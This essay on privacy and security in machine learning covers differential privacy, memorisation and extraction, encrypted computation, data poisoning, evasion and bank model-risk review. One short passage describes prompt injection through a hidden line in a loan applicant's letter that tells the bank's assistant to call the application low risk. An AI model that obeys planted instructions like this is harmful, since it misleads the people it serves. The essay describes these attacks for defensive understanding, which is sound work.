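Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method to train a one-billion-weight Google language model from scratch. They took 100,000 steps with $\sigma\approx0.61$ and about 518,000 examples per batch. The batches are so large because the noise, spread over a billion weights, has a total length of roughly 19,000 times $C$, the most that any one example can contribute. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the useful part of the step. The team chose these settings by building on McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, who worked out how computing power, privacy and performance trade off against one another.

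VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2$, which allows a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the worst case, someone who was 50% sure that a passage was in the training data could become 88% sure. The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than a person. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a passage with seven copies, the general bound on this factor rises to $e^{14}$, which is over a million.

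Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that the difficulty of interpreting $\varepsilon$ is a bad reason to prefer other techniques and may lead decision-makers to choose unsafe ones. That seems right, since other methods aren't safer just because they have no $\varepsilon$ to interpret. But a company that advertises "differential privacy" should still say what its $\varepsilon$ is and what it protects.

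### How models memorise their training data

A language model learns to predict the next token in its training text. It improves mostly by learning general patterns, but these can't predict a stranger's phone number. Training can still reduce the error on that text by making those exact digits more probable, especially if the number appears several times. This is called memorisation, and getting the model to reproduce the memorised text is called extraction. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the common test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and check whether it produces the other 50.

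A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages that were in a model's training data with similar passages that were not. When the model had to produce only the last 10 tokens, it reproduced about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from predictable text.

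Guessing can't explain longer matches. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering two entire novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, in full or in quotations, while a medical record may appear only once. The recovered novels are therefore better evidence about copyright than about privacy.

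Differential privacy seems to help. Sinha and colleagues ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples. They detected some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, and none in VaultGemma. As Cooper and colleagues point out, failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it, but differential privacy also provides a mathematical guarantee.

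### Does noise make models better?

Liu told Lorica that "there could be a chance" the noise also makes a model more general, because memorisation could be due to overfitting. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training data and does worse on new cases.

Part of this claim must be true, because if no single example can affect a model much, the model can't do much better on its training examples than on similar new ones. But a model that does equally badly on both also meets this condition. A model can also memorise some of its training data without overfitting much. A language model could memorise a thousand phone numbers from trillions of tokens of text with no visible effect on its average error, so preventing this wouldn't noticeably improve its predictions.

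The test scores that Sinha and colleagues published show a large loss:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the VaultGemma team says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than VaultGemma, so private training doesn't account for the whole gap between them.

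*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data but is twice the size. Each model wrote Wikipedia articles, and another model checked their claims against the real ones. On science topics, 50.3% of Gemma 2's claims were accurate, compared with 39.5% of VaultGemma's. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, although the real articles were written after its training ended.

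They also trained an existing model, GPT-J, further on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles, which is closer to what a company with sensitive records might do. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, accuracy reached 33.8% at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon=8$, so the extra training apparently added no knowledge of these topics at the stricter setting. The noise didn't noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge. But Sinha and colleagues warn that adding privacy only at this later stage leaves all the original training data exposed.

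More favorably for Liu, the private version of GPT-J had lower perplexity on many of the science topics. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. But the private version still got fewer facts right, so a developer who checked only perplexity could miss the loss of accuracy. The science articles were also part of the extra training data, so this isn't a clean test of overfitting.

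The damage occurs because the training method cannot distinguish a fact found in only a few documents from a private detail. Ramesh and colleagues trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it could recall facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon=13$ or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Private models also tend to state something false instead of leaving out what they haven't learned. Ramesh and colleagues think this happens because the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones.

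Liu presented her idea only as a possibility, and it may hold for a small classifier with too little data. Developers have simpler ways to reduce overfitting in that case, such as stopping the training earlier. For language models, the evidence so far is that protecting privacy reduces accuracy, so a company should do it for the privacy rather than to improve the model.

### Federated learning and encrypted data

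Adding noise to the gradients or the final weights protects people from whoever uses the model, but not from the company that trains it, which still holds all their data. Lorica's keynote essay also recommended *federated learning*, which Google was already using for suggested replies on phones. Google sends the current model to many phones, each phone computes an update from its own messages, and Google averages the updates. The messages stay on the phones, but each update depends on them and can reveal something about them. The finished model can also memorise text, as other models can. Federated learning therefore works best when combined with added noise or encryption.

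Alon Kaufman's episode was about *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. His main example, in the excerpts on Gradient Flow, is a client who wants a prediction from another company's model. Suppose a hospital has a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150, and a company's risk score is twice the age plus the blood pressure. The hospital encrypts the two numbers and sends them to the company, but keeps the key. The company uses operations that work on encrypted numbers to double the 60 and add the 150. It gets an encrypted 270, which it can't read, and returns it to the hospital to decrypt.

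The company never sees the patient's data or the score, and the hospital never receives the formula. But the hospital can still work out the formula from the scores, so Kaufman's statement about the client's side, "I will never see your model", isn't guaranteed to hold. If the hospital asks for the score of an imaginary patient with an age of 1 and a blood pressure of 0, it gets back 2, which is the weight on age. Two more questions give it the whole formula. Copying a neural network takes far more questions and may give only an approximation, but encryption doesn't prevent it, and the company can't see that the questions are odd. Encryption also doesn't stop the answers from revealing something about the people in the model's training data. A company that worries about either risk needs to limit the number of questions, add noise, or both.

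Computing on encrypted data is also slow, because an encrypted number takes up far more space than the original and each operation on it takes many steps. In most of these systems, the encrypted number also contains a small random error that grows with every operation, so during a long calculation the computer has to stop and run a slow procedure to reduce it. Many systems handle only addition and multiplication efficiently, so developers have to approximate the other functions in a neural network, which can make the answers less accurate. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2019) describes the task as balancing accuracy, security and the amount of computation.

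Kaufman told Lorica that trials he had seen four or five years earlier had fascinating but impractical results, and that "now it's becoming feasible". He called training models on encrypted data the next frontier. His company was combining homomorphic encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers each hold a meaningless-looking share of the data and calculate the answer together. He said the company got "impressive performance" on genomic data, but the excerpts give no timings. Lorica was more cautious in his essay on risk, calling speed "the main bottleneck" even for making predictions with a finished model.

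The two statements are compatible if "feasible" means feasible for small models and customers who can wait. Barenholz and Keri (2019) gave a longer timetable in *Data science without seeing the data*, a talk at an O'Reilly conference. They worked for the software company Intuit, which was investing in adopting homomorphic encryption, and said the move from theory to practice "will take many years".

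Secure multi-party computation has since become fast enough for some uses. Two computers with graphics processors can recognise the sounds in a speech recording in less time than the recording lasts, provided that both follow the protocol. But *Private Machine Learning via Multi-Party* (Schneider, June 2026), nearly eight years after Kaufman's episode, still listed performance among the field's open challenges, along with scalability, energy efficiency and usability.

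## Security, model review and explanations

Parvez Ahammad, who led data science at the web company Instart Logic, warned in 2017 that attackers adapt to whatever model the defenders choose. According to the excerpts on Gradient Flow, he pointed listeners to research at Berkeley on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In *evasion*, the attacker instead alters the inputs to the finished model. Lorica and his O'Reilly colleague Mike Loukides wrote about both kinds of attack in 2019.

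### Poisoning and evasion

Lorica and Loukides give Tay as an example of poisoning. Tay was an experimental Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who chatted with it. Some of them sent it racist and antisemitic messages, and it soon produced such messages itself.

A bank could face a less noticeable attack of this kind. Suppose a gang takes out 200 small loans, naming the same invented employer each time, and repays them all. The bank includes these records when it trains its next model, and the model learns that people with this employer are safe borrowers. The gang then applies for large loans and disappears. Testing the model wouldn't have warned the bank. If the bank had randomly split its records in half for training and testing, about 100 of the gang's loans would have been in the test half, and they would have fit the pattern the model had learned.

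As an example of evasion, Lorica and Loukides cite research in which changing a single pixel made an image classifier mistake a ship for a car. The altered picture only has to cross the boundary between the model's categories, so it can still look like a ship to a person.

Many tiny changes can have the same effect. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.02, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the total by $10{,}000\times0.02\times0.01=2$. That is enough to misclassify any picture whose total is less than 2 from the cut-off, and most people wouldn't see the difference.

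Ahammad suggested designing systems on the assumption that an adversary will respond to them. Lorica and Loukides recommended attacking one's own models with tools that generate misleading images, but said that nobody would ever be able to call a model "verifiably safe". Passing such tests shows only that a model behaves reasonably well against known attacks.

Language models have made one kind of attack much easier. In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. An applicant's letter could include a line telling the bank's assistant to describe the application as low risk. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights. Gradient Flow reported in a 2025 survey of AI governance that many organisations had no procedure for handling prompt injection.

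### Source data and provenance

Andrew Burt's second episode was about a white paper he wrote with Daniel Geer, a cybersecurity pioneer. In O'Reilly's *How machine learning impacts information security*, Burt predicted "less and less source code" and "more and more source data". A programmer can read a conventional program's source code to find out why it misbehaves. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, so Burt wanted companies to know the data's *provenance*, meaning where it came from, who had handled it and whether it was still intact.

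In *Flat Light*, Burt and Geer (2018) treat provenance as part of integrity, the traditional security goal of protecting data from tampering. They argue that integrity now matters more than confidentiality, because breaches will happen whatever a company does, and afterwards it has to know which data it can still trust. Security teams used to ask only whether someone had tampered with the data. Burt told Lorica that this yes-or-no question doesn't suit training data, which represents the world only to some degree.

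The gang's loans support his point. Apart from the employer's name, the records are accurate, and nobody altered them after the bank created them, but they are a bad guide to who will repay a large loan. Provenance wouldn't expose them either, since they came from the bank's own lending system. Provenance helps more with outside data. If the bank buys employment records and learns in June that someone altered the supplier's files in March, it can remove everything the supplier has sent since March and retrain the model.

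Lorica and Loukides recommend recording each data set's sources, collection methods and biases, then testing automatically for sudden departures from that description. Such a test might detect 200 borrowers who share the same unfamiliar employer, though the gang could try to avoid detection by inventing 50 employers instead.

Since some failures will get through, Burt and Geer want security teams to focus on repairing them quickly. Suppose a model works properly for 100 days on average before something corrupts it, and the company needs 10 days to notice and fix the problem. The model is then faulty for 10 days in every 110, or 9% of the time. Cutting the repair time to 5 days reduces this to 4.8%, as would doubling the working time to 200 days. The calculation depends on the company noticing the problem, but Burt and Geer worry most about silent failures. It also leaves out harm that no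 repair can undo, such as money already lent to the gang.

### Three lines of defence

Burt's first episode, with his colleague Steven Touw, covered a wider set of failures. In the excerpts on Gradient Flow, he said that lawyers and data scientists live in separate worlds with competing objectives and "need to talk to each other." He proposed *lines of defence*, in which different teams review a model as a company develops, validates and audits it.

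Burt, Shirrell and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Explainability*, set out the details:

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Data owners, who look after the data, and the data scientists who build the model | Document goals, assumptions, data and outcomes to avoid; test the model |
| Validation | Data scientists from other projects; legal staff | Check the data, method and legal analysis; look for risks the developers missed |
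| Audit | Left to the company | Review the assumptions and the handling of alerts, at least every six months |

Burt and colleagues also include domain experts, who understand the problem the model is meant to solve, but don't assign them to a stage. They recommend mixing specialists at every stage so that people don't defend their own territory. They also want the effort to match the possible harm, with less review for film recommendations than for medical decisions.

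Everyone involved should know how to withdraw the model, what would replace it and what the change would cost. The checklist at the end includes whether the auditors have enough authority to withdraw the model themselves. This advice is more concrete than Lorica's essay, which mainly listed who should take part.

### A credit-scoring model under review

Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse loans to applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. The developers and data owners write down what the model is for, which records they will use and what must not happen, such as refusing people because of where they live. They also note which other models they tried and whether they gave up accuracy for a model they could explain. Then they retrain the model several times, leaving out a different input each time. If accuracy hardly changes without the applicant's postcode, they can drop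 the postcode.

For validation, data scientists from another project check the records and the method, while lawyers check whether the bank may use the data this way. Burt and colleagues recommend changing a sensitive input to see how much the model relies on it. If the postcode is still in the model, the reviewers could take 1,000 real applications, change only the postcode and count how many cross the 20% cut-off. If race isn't an input, the reviewers can't test it this way, but several harmless-looking inputs together may still act as a substitute for it.

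Once the model is live, the bank compares new applications with the training data. Suppose 10% of past borrowers were self-employed, and the model predicts that 12% of them will default, when 20% actually do. Across 10,000 loans, that produces 80 more defaults than the bank expected. If an advertising campaign raises the self-employed share to 30%, the excess grows to 240. The defaults may take a year to appear, but an alert about the change in applicants can reach the bank within weeks, which gives it time to act.

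The bank also watches the outputs, such as the share of applicants it refuses. A jump from 20% to 35% could come from a broken data feed or from riskier applicants, so someone has to investigate. A harder problem is that the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it wrongly refuses everyone in one trade, its later training data will contain no new examples of people in that trade repaying, and the error can persist. Burt and colleagues warn that such feedback loops take time and effort to detect. The bank could get the missing data by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants above the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

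Every six months, the auditors review the alerts and how staff responded to them. If they find that nobody acted on the alerts about self-employed applicants, the bank follows its written plan. It might return to the previous model or send these applicants to loan officers, and it tells the staff who use the scores what has changed and why.

Burt and colleagues don't say how bad the results must be before a company has to withdraw a model. The bank could agree in advance to withdraw the model if, for example, defaults exceed the forecast by 25%. Without a threshold like this, the auditors will have to argue with managers whose targets depend on the loans.

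### Where the idea came from

The white paper's main idea was not new, although the Future of Privacy Forum (2018) announced the paper as the "first-ever" framework for managing risk in these models. Burt and colleagues credit the idea to SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance called for "effective challenge" of models by people independent of their developers. Burt and colleagues also note that auditors commonly used three lines of defence. A bank that followed Burt's advice in 2018 was therefore doing roughly what its regulators already wanted, but the advice would have been newer to most other companies.

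US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and says the challengers need expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. But the guidance is not enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It puts less weight than Burt did on how a bank organises its risk staff, and says the quality of validation depends on its rigour instead. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validating it, with extra controls.

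This guidance still covers ordinary credit-scoring models, although the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The current guidance does not cover generative models or agents, which can act on their own.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for examining those systems, using the term "super intelligence" for what it had previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Burt and colleagues made a similar distinction between film recommendations and medicine. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank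 Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework doesn't create supervisory expectations for banks.

### What companies reported in 2025

The Gradient Flow survey gives some idea of how many companies do what Burt recommended. It drew 351 responses between February and May 2025, and most of the results cover the 316 people whose organisations were at least assessing generative AI. Of these, 48% said their organisation monitored AI systems in production and 54% said it had a plan for responding to AI incidents. The most common obstacle to better governance was pressure to get products to market quickly, which 45% of all respondents and 56% of technical leaders named.

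The 54% figure probably overstates how prepared companies were. Respondents could only answer yes or no, so a two-page document counted as much as a plan that staff had rehearsed. Gradient Flow suspected that very few plans were thorough, and only 16% of respondents reported having tools for reporting AI incidents.

The monitoring figure is harder to interpret because only 30% of organisations had put generative AI into production, and some of the others may have had no AI system to monitor. Gradient Flow gives the monitoring rate for small companies as 9% in its key findings but 29% near the end, so neither number is reliable.

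The 316 respondents weren't a random sample. Gradient Flow, Lorica's own site, recruited them through its newsletter, industry partners, advertising and the newsletter of Pacific AI, the survey's sponsor. If the sample had been random, the margin of error on the 48% figure would be about 5.5 percentage points.

### What a company has to explain

A bank can review its model carefully without telling refused applicants why they were refused. When Touw spoke to Lorica, many companies feared that the GDPR would require them to explain exactly how a model reached each conclusion. Touw thought they were overreacting. He said a company could explain what data went in and the logic of what it was trying to solve, but "you don't have to explain every neuron in the neural net".

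The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 on how companies must explain automated decisions. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

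Suppose the bank calculates risk, in per cent, as

$$20+4\times\text{missed payments}-0.2\times\text{income in thousands of euros}.$$

An applicant with three missed payments and an income of €30,000 scores 26%, and the bank refuses her a loan. She would have scored 18% with one missed payment, or 20% with an income of €60,000, and either score would have got her the loan. The bank can find this by running the model again with different inputs, which also works for a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

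Touw was therefore right about the neurons, but his description was too lenient on companies. A company could meet it by sending every applicant the same letter, while the court wants an account of how the company used that applicant's own data.

The court also limited the common excuse that the information is a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Explanations can expose trade secrets, since anyone who collects enough "what if" answers can work out the formula, just as a hospital could work out a company's model from the answers to encrypted questions.

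### Whether explanations help people

The Gradient Flow notes for Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh's episode mention the importance of using human subjects in interpretability studies. Her research, which she presented at an O'Reilly conference three weeks after the episode, is a good reason to use them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They showed people models that behaved identically but had either few or many inputs, and were either clear, with their workings visible, or black boxes. Any difference in what people did came from the presentation, not from better predictions. In the bank example, a loan officer with the clear model would see the formula, and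 one with the black box would see only the applicant's details and the 26%.

People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

A loan officer might make the same error. For example, an applicant's record might show 12 missed payments, all on the day her bank's computers failed, and the formula might give her a risk of 62%. An officer with the formula may check the arithmetic, find it correct and refuse her, when looking at the record might have shown that 12 missed payments in one day was odd.

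The result doesn't extend to every kind of explanation. The experiments compared ways of showing a model and did not test tools such as LIME, which Lorica linked to in his notes. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. The participants were also using predictions rather than appealing against them. Someone refused a loan knows her own history and has a strong reason to look for mistakes, so the information the EU court described may help her even if a formula distracts a loan officer.

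Poursabzi-Sangdeh's episode also covered the lack of standard measures for comparing explanation methods. Researchers were still examining such measures in 2026, when *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* audited benchmarks for Shapley values, a popular method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction.

Her findings cast doubt on Ahammad's hope that people could inspect something about a system and conclude that its result was trustworthy. They are less of a problem for his practical advice, which was to try deep learning first to see whether a problem is solvable, and then look for an explainable model that also does the job. Developers can check a simpler model more easily, but they shouldn't assume that its users will catch its mistakes. A bank could test whether seeing the formula helps loan officers catch errors by giving it to half of them and only the score to the other half,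 planting 20 known errors among ordinary applications, and counting how many each group catches.
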